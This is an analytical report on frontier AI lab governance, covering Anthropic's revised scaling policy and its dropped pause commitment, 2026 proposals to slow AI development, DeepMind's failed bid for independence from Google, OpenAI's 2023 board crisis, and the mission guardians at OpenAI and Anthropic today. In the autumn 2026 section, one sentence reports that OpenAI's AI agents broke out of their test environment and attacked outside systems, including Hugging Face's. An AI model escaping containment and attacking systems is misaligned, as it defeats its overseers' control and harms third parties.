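For some critics this was the second such disappointment. Ruben Bloom says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing forward the frontier of AI capabilities. Zvi had the same impression, and says Anthropic's models are now clearly at the frontier. He allows that the company may never have strictly promised to hold back, since much of the evidence comes from private conversations. But he thinks Anthropic knew people were making career decisions based on that belief and didn't correct them.

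Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new policy, grants much of this. In a reply that Zvi reproduces, he says the company and many of its staff presented a "much more ironclad view" of the commitments in 2023 and 2024 than they should have. He calls this "pretty poor judgement" and includes himself in the criticism. He also says that by January 2025 staff had wide access to early discussion of something like version 3.0. Anthropic published two more versions with the pause commitment after that. It had not necessarily decided on the change by then, but outsiders relied on the promise for a year after insiders had begun to consider replacing it.

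The 2023 text supports the critics on the pause. Anthropic had always said that it would revise the RSP, so it broke no rule about how it could do so. But it did break the promise as many people understood it, and Anthropic employees had encouraged that understanding.

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but later came to approve of parts of it. They worried less than others about losing the promise to pause because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to keep it. They think Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise, pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and then use the exception, which would tempt it to play down the risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer. They also value the Risk Reports, especially because they cover models the public can't use.

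They still think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a company that stops work sends a far stronger warning than one that publishes a worrying report and carries on. They fear that other labs will weaken their promises without adding Anthropic's new reports, and they note that Anthropic mostly grades itself. They also argue that if no company can solve the problem alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic moved in that direction in June, when it wrote in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency rules were "no longer sufficient" and that governments had to do more.

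### Rivals' clauses about rivals

Other labs have their own exceptions. In April 2025 OpenAI added one to its safety framework that allows it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the overall danger would not meaningfully increase as a result.

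That February, Google DeepMind had presented the safeguards in its framework as recommendations for the whole industry, and had written that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did the same. A year later, Anthropic made a similar distinction between its recommendations for the industry and its own commitments. Shortly before Anthropic's change, the heads of both companies suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

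Each exception is reasonable for one lab, but together they make every lab's safeguards fragile. If one developer releases a dangerous model without safeguards, every lab with such a clause may lower its own standards, and each can truthfully say that it did not go first. The clauses would maintain standards only if labs matched improvements as readily as lapses. Anthropic has promised to try to copy better safeguards, which partly meets this condition.

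### The calls to slow down in autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and because a group of OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of their test environment and attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

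He proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and promised that Anthropic would do so whatever the others did. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He warned that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

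His rivals responded within days. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Hassabis said the direction was right but the details were unsettled (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026, *Who Can Say No?*). Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

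An agreement between A and B needs a way for each to find out whether the other is cheating, and evaluators inside the labs could provide it. But admitting evaluators does not itself slow any lab down, so the labs had agreed on the least demanding part of the plan. Musk's suggestion would not limit recursive self-improvement, because a lab can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

Anthropic then took a more expensive step alone. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not far enough along. He said no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, though it continued smaller-scale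 research. Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI should become.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help improve later ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days for everyone, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. The critic Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate it nearly left him speechless. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and extremely dangerous AI.

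On that assumption, six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, and perhaps much less, since Anthropic can keep using its older models for research in the meantime. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. In September Amodei had written that even an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. The longer waits could provide roughly the lower end of that.

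### Explanation and excuse

The November delay is hard to reconcile with the claim that no lab can slow down unless the others do. Anthropic gave up at least six weeks of training with no promise from OpenAI to match it. Its shares rose 15.9% the day it announced the delay, although one day's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a longer pause. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the labs cannot slow down because of the capital already committed to them, but six weeks is a small interruption to contracts that run for years. The competition account is still plausible in a weaker form, in which a lab can manage short delays alone but not long ones.

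Competition also explains why Anthropic widened the RSP's exception for rivals in 2024. It explains less well why Anthropic removed the pause altogether, because that exception already allowed the company to continue if a careless competitor got ahead. A lab with no rivals would also have struggled with unclear test results and impossible security standards, but it could have waited for better tests and security, so competition still made those problems urgent.

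Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", though it says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Amodei asks for a law that would bind every lab. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company has also promised a policy framework on the speed of AI research.

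A lab would behave much like this if it sincerely wanted to slow down but feared its rivals, or if it enjoyed the race and expected no such law to pass. Each lab also adds to the competition that the others complain about. When Anthropic speeds up, it gives OpenAI a reason to hurry, regardless of what Amodei writes in his essays.

Anthropic's waiting period could test the competition account. Anthropic chose 14 days while recommending at least 60 for everyone, and Amodei says it may lengthen the wait. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted a 60-day wait that outsiders could verify, and Anthropic stayed at 14, fear of falling behind them could no longer explain its shorter wait.

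## Two tests of independent control: DeepMind from 2014 to 2021 and OpenAI in 2023

Anthropic chose its own waiting period and can change it. DeepMind's founders wanted a firmer arrangement, in which a body responsible for the mission could overrule the people running the business. They spent about seven years trying to get one from Google and failed. OpenAI had such a body from the start. In November 2023 its directors dismissed the chief executive, but within five days they agreed to his return.

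### The safety board Google promised

Google agreed to create an ethics and safety board for DeepMind when it bought the company in January 2014. The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* reports that the public learned of this only from a leak. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind who had not seen the details of the negotiations, told the newspaper that Google's offer was not the best financially and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the promised board.

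Under the contract that Hodson reported in 2019, the board would control any AGI that DeepMind built, but no AGI existed yet. In the meantime, as Tallinn understood it, the board would "oversee and consult" on DeepMind's work, which is a much vaguer role. Nobody has published terms that would have let the board stop a product or block a budget.

The board met in August 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. *Ego, Fear and Money*, a history of the AI race that The New York Times published in 2023, reports that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, attended with Musk and Reid Hoffman. Suleyman warned that the public would turn against Google as AI replaced jobs, but Page thought the worry was overblown. The board does not seem to have met again. By December, Musk and Hoffman were both backing OpenAI. This gave Google a fair objection to outside oversight, since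 two of the outsiders on its board were now funding a competitor.

Hassabis did not disclose this in January 2016, when he told reporters that the board was "progressing very well" and that its purpose for now was to educate its members. A year later DeepMind still would not say who sat on the board or whether it had officially met. A spokesperson said that DeepMind needed independent experts "from outside the field of AI". Such experts would be less likely to start a rival lab but would take longer to understand what they were overseeing.

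The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the secrecy, saying it was probably more important to do the job well than to do it quickly. But DeepMind did set up public oversight of its health work. It named the members of a separate panel, which first met in June 2016, and Suleyman said they would be unpaid and free to speak publicly. Google took over the health business in 2018 and the panel closed.

### Project Mario

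*The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis and DeepMind, uses the name Project Mario for the years of negotiation that followed. The Critic's *DeepMind delusion* (2026) notes that Hassabis cooperated with Mallaby at length, so the book is probably a better source on what DeepMind's founders wanted than on why Google refused.

DeepMind's founders proposed more than one structure, though the proposals may have been versions of a single plan. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman describes a plan to make DeepMind a "global interest company", with a board of independent trustees in addition to the directors who ran the business. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the founders had also sought a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). British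 nonprofits often use a company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders. Its members promise to cover a small amount of its debts and take no profits.

| Structure | Who would have had the last word | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and safety board, promised in 2014 | The board, but only over AGI | One known meeting, in August 2015 |
| "Global interest company" | Independent trustees would have shared power with the directors | Google never agreed to it |
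| Legal form used by nonprofits | No single company, which was the founders' reason for wanting it | Google called off the talks in April 2021 |
| Ethics board announced in 2021 | Mostly senior Google executives | Google's choice in place of independence |

Google offered an oversight board when it wanted to buy DeepMind, let the board lapse, discussed independence for years and then withdrew from the talks. Hassabis told staff on a video call in April 2021 that the effort to gain independence was over. He said a new ethics board would review DeepMind's research and how Google applied it. That board was made up of Google executives, so it might give good advice but could not protect DeepMind from Google.

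Google's position is understandable because it owned DeepMind and was covering its large losses, as *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* points out. The founders were asking Google to keep paying for research while giving up control of the results, and they had little to offer in return except staying. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) cites Mallaby as saying that Hassabis was not always attached to the Google deal. But a founder who quit would have left behind the patents, the computers and most of the staff.

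Hassabis concluded that the important thing was to take part in Google's decisions. Suleyman left, and in 2022 he co-founded a new lab, Inflection AI, as a public benefit corporation. Two years later Microsoft hired him and most of Inflection's staff. The company's legal purpose bound its directors but did not prevent its researchers from leaving.

Informal influence over a lab lasts only as long as its owner allows. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Hassabis moved from chief executive of Google DeepMind to chairman in August 2026. A Google spokesperson called this an expanded role in science and long-term strategy, but three DeepMind engineers disagreed. They told Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, and that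 without its own chief executive the lab was losing some of its independence. One called the change a "small step" in a trend that was already under way. Hassabis may still have plenty of influence, but he doesn't have the legal right to it that he and Suleyman had asked for.

### What OpenAI's board could do

OpenAI's directors had most of the powers that DeepMind's founders never got. Besides controlling the business and deciding when it had reached AGI, they could add or remove board members by majority vote, according to *Non-profit motives*, an article from the week of the crisis. They could also dismiss the chief executive. They had a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success "or even its survival", according to *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, a New Yorker investigation by Farrow and Marantz (2026).

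OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were co-founders who worked at the company. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner studied AI policy at Georgetown University. These three held no equity in OpenAI. Removing Altman required a majority of four votes, so they could not do it unless Brockman or Sutskever joined them.

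Sutskever later confirmed in court that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*. At the other directors' request, he compiled memos drawing on some 70 pages of internal messages and personnel documents, and sent them as disappearing messages. (In an earlier deposition, he had mentioned a 52-page document.) The memo on Altman opens with a list of alleged habits, starting with "Lying". Farrow and Marantz, who read the memos, say the memos also accuse Altman of deceiving executives and directors about the company's internal safety procedures.

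The board told the public almost none of this. On Friday 17 November 2023 it announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It said that his lack of candour had hindered it in exercising its responsibilities and that it had lost confidence in him, but gave no example (OpenAI, 2023).

That is a serious reason for a board like OpenAI's, whose part-time directors depended on the chief executive for most of what they knew and could not weigh the mission against the business if he misled them. But without an example, staff could not tell whether Altman had hidden something dangerous or merely annoyed the directors. Microsoft's executives had their own theory. Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues on the Sunday that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" (email published by Internal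 Tech Emails, 2026).

### The five days

The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. It expected Brockman to stay on as an employee, but he resigned. Altman went home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". Lawyers worked in a room next to his bedroom, and well-connected friends joined by phone and video. His advisers made a public case for his return while the board said nothing.

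Altman spent the weekend negotiating with the four directors who had removed him. On Sunday they confirmed that he would not come back and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft, "together with colleagues".

On Monday more than 500 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees signed a petition threatening to follow them, Fortune (2023) reported, and the number kept rising. Sutskever signed too, so the board lost its fourth vote. He testified in 2026 that changing sides was a "Hail Mary", and that otherwise "the company would be destroyed", according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). He had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first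 about Microsoft's plans.

The directors had also met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have run OpenAI. Sutskever said he was "not excited" by the idea. It was the closest OpenAI has come to doing what its Charter describes, which is to stop competing with a safety-minded rival and help it. However, the directors seem to have considered the merger because they were in trouble, not because Anthropic was close to AGI.

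Late on Tuesday 21 November the directors agreed to take Altman back.

### Equity, the job offer and computing

When the board fired Altman, Thrive Capital was in the final stages of buying staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that by Saturday three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the deal to go ahead, or thought the price would fall. The sale was set to go ahead again as soon as Altman was reinstated. The Information reported that the buyers would take up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. Divided equally among 700 people, $1 billion is about $1.4 million each, though not all of the sellers were employees.

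Investors knew how to use the employees' leverage. Fortune's *In the battle to bring Altman back to OpenAI* (2023) observed during the crisis that OpenAI's other backers had far less influence than Microsoft and exerted it mostly through the employees. Fortune also reported that a venture-capital firm was said to have helped draft the petition. The signatures may have been sincere, but the staff's revolt was hard to tell apart from the investors' campaign.

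Employees who resigned, though, would have helped destroy the value of their own shares. Microsoft's offer made their threat credible. Nadella testified in 2026 that within 24 hours of the firing, Microsoft had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ OpenAI's staff. Microsoft estimated that hiring them would cost nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar, about twice the $13 billion it had invested in OpenAI. Much of that would have compensated them for the equity they were leaving behind.

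Computing made Microsoft's offer worth accepting. Researchers who resign from a frontier lab usually lose the machines they need for their work, and few other employers can provide similar ones. Microsoft, which already ran the servers that OpenAI used, promised Altman's new team what Nadella called "the resources needed for their success". It did not need to threaten to switch off OpenAI's servers, and no public evidence indicates that it did.

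The offer also changed what the directors could achieve by refusing to back down. Their duty allowed them to let OpenAI fail if the mission required it. But if the staff moved to Microsoft, they would continue the same research in an ordinary company, without a board responsible for the mission. In Weiss's example, a conscientious director can keep a harmful product off the market by letting the company close. OpenAI's directors could not count on that, because Microsoft was ready to restart the work within days.

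The OpenAI board's power to declare AGI did not help it either, because Microsoft wanted to hire the researchers and already had a licence to what they had built so far.

The board made its own position worse by acting fast, telling nobody who mattered in advance and refusing to explain itself afterwards. Nadella complained that "surprises are bad" and said OpenAI's governance had to change (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). Murati's behaviour suggests that the directors would not have won even if they had published Sutskever's memos. She had given Sutskever material for them, so she knew at least part of the case against Altman, and she still wanted him to remain chief executive. She testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman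 sowed 'chaos'*).

### The new board and the outside review

Altman demanded that the directors who had fired him resign. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley did, but D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers took the third seat. Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the board. In OpenAI's announcement of his return, Altman thanked Microsoft's leaders, who had been "ready to welcome all of us" if the negotiations failed.

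The departing directors had asked for an investigation of the allegations against Altman and a new board independent enough to oversee it. They got the investigation, but Farrow and Marantz's reporting raises doubts about the board's independence. They report that Taylor and Summers were chosen after close conversations with Altman, and quote a text message in which Altman asked Nadella to approve the three-man board with himself as chief executive, "and then bret handles the investigation". McCauley later said in a deposition that when Taylor was previously considered for a board seat, she had worried about his deference to Altman.

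A committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale in December. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, they attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman. They found that the earlier directors had described their reasons accurately, had acted within their "broad discretion" and had not expected to destabilise the company. They also found that the directors had rushed the decision, made no full inquiry and given Altman no chance to respond. They concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

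WilmerHale accepted that OpenAI's board had the discretion to dismiss its chief executive, so the board did not need conduct that obliged it to do so. The new directors took the findings as grounds for full confidence in Altman. They returned him to the board and elected three more members, all current or former senior executives: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, formerly of Sony, and Fidji Simo of the delivery company Instacart.

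According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale also found that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances did not drive the decision. This is strong evidence against the popular story that the board fired Altman to slow AI down. The finding is harder to reconcile with Sutskever's memos, which accused Altman of misleading colleagues about safety procedures. The directors may have cared about the deception rather than the particular procedures. But a board still has a safety problem if it can't trust what it is told about safety reviews, even if no product is dangerous.

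Outsiders cannot settle the point, because OpenAI released only its own summary of WilmerHale's inquiry. The firm wrote no report and briefed Summers and Taylor orally, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of the New Yorker investigation. These two men most needed to know whether Altman should have been reinstated, but both had joined the board as part of the deal that reinstated him. In an interview published as *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow contrasted the lack of a written report with the firm's inquiries into the failed companies Enron and WorldCom, which led to hundreds of published pages. There can be good legal reasons not to put findings in writing when lawsuits are likely.

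### What the former directors have said since

Toner and McCauley responded to the review with a joint statement, quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). They hoped the new board would hold OpenAI to its mission, and said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". One former director had already denied that firing Altman was meant to damage the company. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* quotes the director as saying, "Our goal in firing Sam was to strengthen OpenAI".

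When Musk's lawsuit came to trial in 2026, jurors heard former directors again describe a pattern in which Altman was not candid and resisted the board's oversight, according to Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial*. Sutskever said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. He also agreed that the process of removing Altman had "seemed rushed".

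Shivon Zilis, who had left the board before the firing, testified that directors had "voiced extreme concern" because OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling them. If so, the board, which was responsible for the mission, had no part in the most important commercial decision the company had made. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she was not a neutral witness. Murati, who has no such ties to Musk, said Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite".

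When Musk's lawyer put the accusations to Altman, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of it (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). He has told Farrow and Marantz that the criticism came from his tendency, especially early in his career, to be "too much of a conflict avoider".

Sutskever's testimony has its own complication, because he still owns a stake in OpenAI that he valued at about $7 billion. His reversal saved the company and, with it, the value of his stake. But he also held equity when he voted to fire Altman.

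### Paper powers and real leverage

| | DeepMind, 2014–2021 | OpenAI, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Power on paper | Control of any future AGI, through a board Google had promised | Control of the company, including the right to dismiss its chief executive and decide when it had reached AGI |
| Power used | None that anyone has made public | Dismissal of the chief executive |
| Leverage against it | Google's ownership and funding | The staff's threat to leave, backed by Microsoft's jobs and computers |
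| Result | Google's executives oversee the lab | Altman returned and three of the four directors who removed him left |

Google kept control of DeepMind by declining to sign any agreement. As the owner it could wait, and the founders had nowhere better to take their work. A better contract might have helped DeepMind. OpenAI's directors already had the legal right to decide, but everyone they depended on had somewhere else to go. They needed a chief executive who was ready to take over and whom the staff would follow, and a computing supplier that was not also trying to hire their researchers.

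The mission-drift account fits OpenAI best. It predicts that a guardian who threatens the value of the business will lose to the people with a stake in it, and that happened in less than a week. It explains motive less well, because Murati and Sutskever both said they were trying to preserve the organisation. DeepMind's founders did not drift from their mission. They were still asking for independence seven years after they had been paid, but Google, as the owner, had the right to refuse.

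The labs say that commercial backing serves their mission, so an independent board should rarely have to oppose the backers. DeepMind's history partly supports this, since Google paid for years of scientific research that made little money, and no public record shows it giving an order that an independent board would have blocked. OpenAI's defenders can add that WilmerHale found no dispute over safety in 2023, and that the lab's collapse would have helped nobody. But OpenAI had told the public that its board could overrule commercial interests. Investors and staff learned from the crisis that they could reverse the board's decision, regardless of what it was about.

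DeepMind's founders spent years asking for trustees who could overrule them, which would be surprising if the missions were mainly useful for recruitment and control. But independence from Google would also have given Hassabis and Suleyman more freedom, and the trustees might have been their friends. Sutskever's conduct is stronger evidence against this sceptical view, because he put the company that made him rich at risk. Altman's conduct fits the view better, since he helped to pick the people who would judge him, and the director he wanted in charge of the investigation ran it.

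Competition explains the least about how either dispute began. Google ended the talks a year and a half before ChatGPT set off the commercial race, and OpenAI's directors were not trying to slow the company down. Competition for researchers did decide how the OpenAI crisis ended, because staff who opposed the board's decision had another employer to go to. Competition has since affected DeepMind too. Axios describes the changes of August 2026 as part of Google's struggle to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, but by then DeepMind had gone five years without any prospect of a board that could object.

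## Whether today's mission guardians are too weak or too strong

OpenAI's board failed to remove Sam Altman in November 2023 because the company could not run without its staff or Microsoft. To restructure in 2025, OpenAI needed the consent of the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could go to court to stop it. They used that power to make OpenAI accept binding terms that protect some of the nonprofit's powers. Anthropic's trust gained the right to elect most of the company's directors and kept it when Anthropic sold shares to the public. Both labs now have mission guardians with considerable legal power, and scholars disagree about whether they will use it too little or too much.

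### How OpenAI's nonprofit stayed in control

OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have left the nonprofit as a minority shareholder that ran charitable work. A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general on 9 April 2025, and a group of former employees petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware that month to block the plan, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

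On 5 May OpenAI conceded on control. In its announcement, OpenAI (2025) credited "civic leaders" and "constructive dialogue" with the two offices. It still needed those officials' consent, so it had reason to be polite, but the final terms include so much that it had not offered in December that the officials' influence is hard to doubt. Ten days after the reversal, OpenAI was still defending itself, and in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) it accused the coalition of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

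OpenAI still wanted to remove the profit cap. Altman told staff that the cap had made sense when one lab looked likely to dominate AGI but didn't "in a world of many great AGI companies". On that reasoning, few investors would ever reach the cap, so keeping it should have cost them little. OpenAI gave a better argument in December, that investors wanted ordinary shares.

The two states negotiated the details for almost six more months. Delaware hired a New York law firm and the investment bank Moelis to help, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*. Press reports in January 2025 had put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain calculates as between 9% and 19% of the company. By October the stake had grown to 26%, worth about $130 billion.

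### What the October 2025 terms allow

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the business, now called OpenAI Group PBC, and can replace them at any time. According to OpenAI, Microsoft then held about 27% of the shares, and employees and other investors held 47%.

Those other shareholders can push back only by removing directors. Holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can together remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months, as two Harvard legal scholars explain (Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*). If votes follow shareholdings, that required 49.3% of the company in October 2025. Shareholders other than the Foundation and Microsoft held 47%, so no removal could pass without Microsoft. Fried and Reiter think the power matters little anyway, because the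 Foundation would choose the replacements. Not For Private Gain expresses more concern, since shareholders could remove the directors who take the mission most seriously.

The OpenAI Foundation has its strongest powers over safety. Its Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. The company's directors must consider only the mission on such questions. But outsiders don't know exactly which decisions count as "safety and security", because OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's rights.

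The Foundation can also veto a change of mission and some mergers and sales. It must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or a new mission, and senior executives must be available to meet with the attorneys general's offices at least once a quarter. These are among 20 conditions that the two states obtained.

OpenAI's nonprofit gave up its right to govern AGI, and Microsoft's licence no longer excludes AGI. Directors may now balance the mission against profit, except on safety and security. Not For Private Gain criticises this exception for leaving out decisions such as lobbying, where the mission and profit can also conflict.

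The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed. The Foundation's 26% stake already gave it such a reason, but the warrant adds a reward for very fast growth.

OpenAI said the overlap between the two boards would avoid "fragmented governance". Only Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the safety committee, sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's, and OpenAI had a year to name a second such director. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and safety committee, with a non-voting observer seat on the company's board.

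Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He also advises the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. He is unusually well qualified to judge what OpenAI's staff tell the committee. The other Foundation directors still sit on both boards.

### Anthropic's trustees and founders

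Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was to gain power in stages. Under the company's certificate, the trust would elect a majority of directors from May 2027 or once the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised $30 billion in one round in February 2026. The board has since grown from five seats to seven, and the trust elects four of the directors.

The trustees cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic, but the directors they choose can. Fried and Reiter report that in April 2026 the trust's four directors were Daniela Amodei, Reed Hastings of Netflix, the software entrepreneur Jay Kreps and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Amodei, a co-founder, has about 241 million shares, according to Financial Express. *Anthropic IPO & Cap Table* (Negi, 2026) gives an offering price of $83 for 18 November, which made her shares worth about $20 billion.

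Anthropic's prospectus gives the founders a separate source of control through a company called Founder LLC, which holds a single "Class F" share. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The seven founders have one vote each on how to use it, so any four can decide. The prospectus describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

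Together the public shareholders have 49.9% of the general vote. They cannot raise that percentage by buying more shares, because the founders' and the trust's votes do not depend on their economic stakes and new shares do not dilute those votes, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Once most of the founders have gone and the Class F share has lapsed, the board will split into three groups serving three-year terms, so a hostile buyer would need more than one annual election to replace most of the directors.

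Formally, the trust controls the board and the founders control nearly everything else that shareholders vote on. But if Daniela Amodei still holds one of the trust's seats, she and the three directors the founders elect would together form a majority of the board. The trustees could replace her. They chose to have her there, perhaps because a board works better with people who know the company, but her presence makes the trust's majority less independent than it looks.

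Anthropic's founders also helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). By January 2026, only one of the original five, Neil Buddy Shah, was still a trustee. Anthropic has since announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank.

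### One model that a safety body wants withheld

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic have each finished a model that would earn billions of dollars. At each lab, a safety body wants to withhold the model and the chief executive wants to release it.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, but Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Foundation's safety committee can overrule that decision and halt the release without having to show that the model failed a test. The company's directors could not lawfully object that the delay would cost too much.

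Altman's best hope would be the rest of the Foundation's board, on which he sits. Boards can usually change who sits on their committees, so a majority of directors could probably replace the members who objected. Doing so to protect profits would breach their duty to the charity, and the attorneys general could sue them. If Altman ignored the committee, the Foundation could threaten to replace the company's directors unless they acted, and those directors could dismiss him.

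At Anthropic, Dario Amodei and other executives would presumably make the first decision about a dangerous model. Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say, and Frazier could recall no explicit requirement to defer to the board. The board's safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, could bring the matter to all seven directors. Four of them could dismiss Amodei or order him to wait.

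If the directors refused, the trustees would have to work through the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. They can, however, remove their own four directors and elect others. The founders could replace the other three, but the trustees' four directors would normally still outvote them.

An older rule might get in the way. Before the listing, some board decisions needed either five of seven votes or the consent of a director elected by certain preferred shareholders. Anthropic kept the list of those decisions in a private agreement, so outsiders never knew whether it covered releases. Preferred shares usually become ordinary shares when a company lists, so the rule may have lapsed.

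Google DeepMind has no comparable guardian. Lévesque quotes its mission as to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". A dispute over a model would go up through Google's management and, if necessary, to the board of Alphabet, an ordinary company. Google's executives might well withhold the model. DeepMind's safety staff could try to persuade them, but could not appeal to anyone whose job was to put the mission above profit.

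| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | Altman or a person he designates | Probably the chief executive | Google's management |
| Who can overrule that decision | The Foundation's safety committee | A majority of the board | Alphabet's board |
| Who elects the directors | The Foundation elects all of them | The trust elects four; the founders' vote decides the other three | Alphabet's shareholders |
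| Who chooses the guardians | The Foundation's own directors | The trustees, after consulting the company | It has none |

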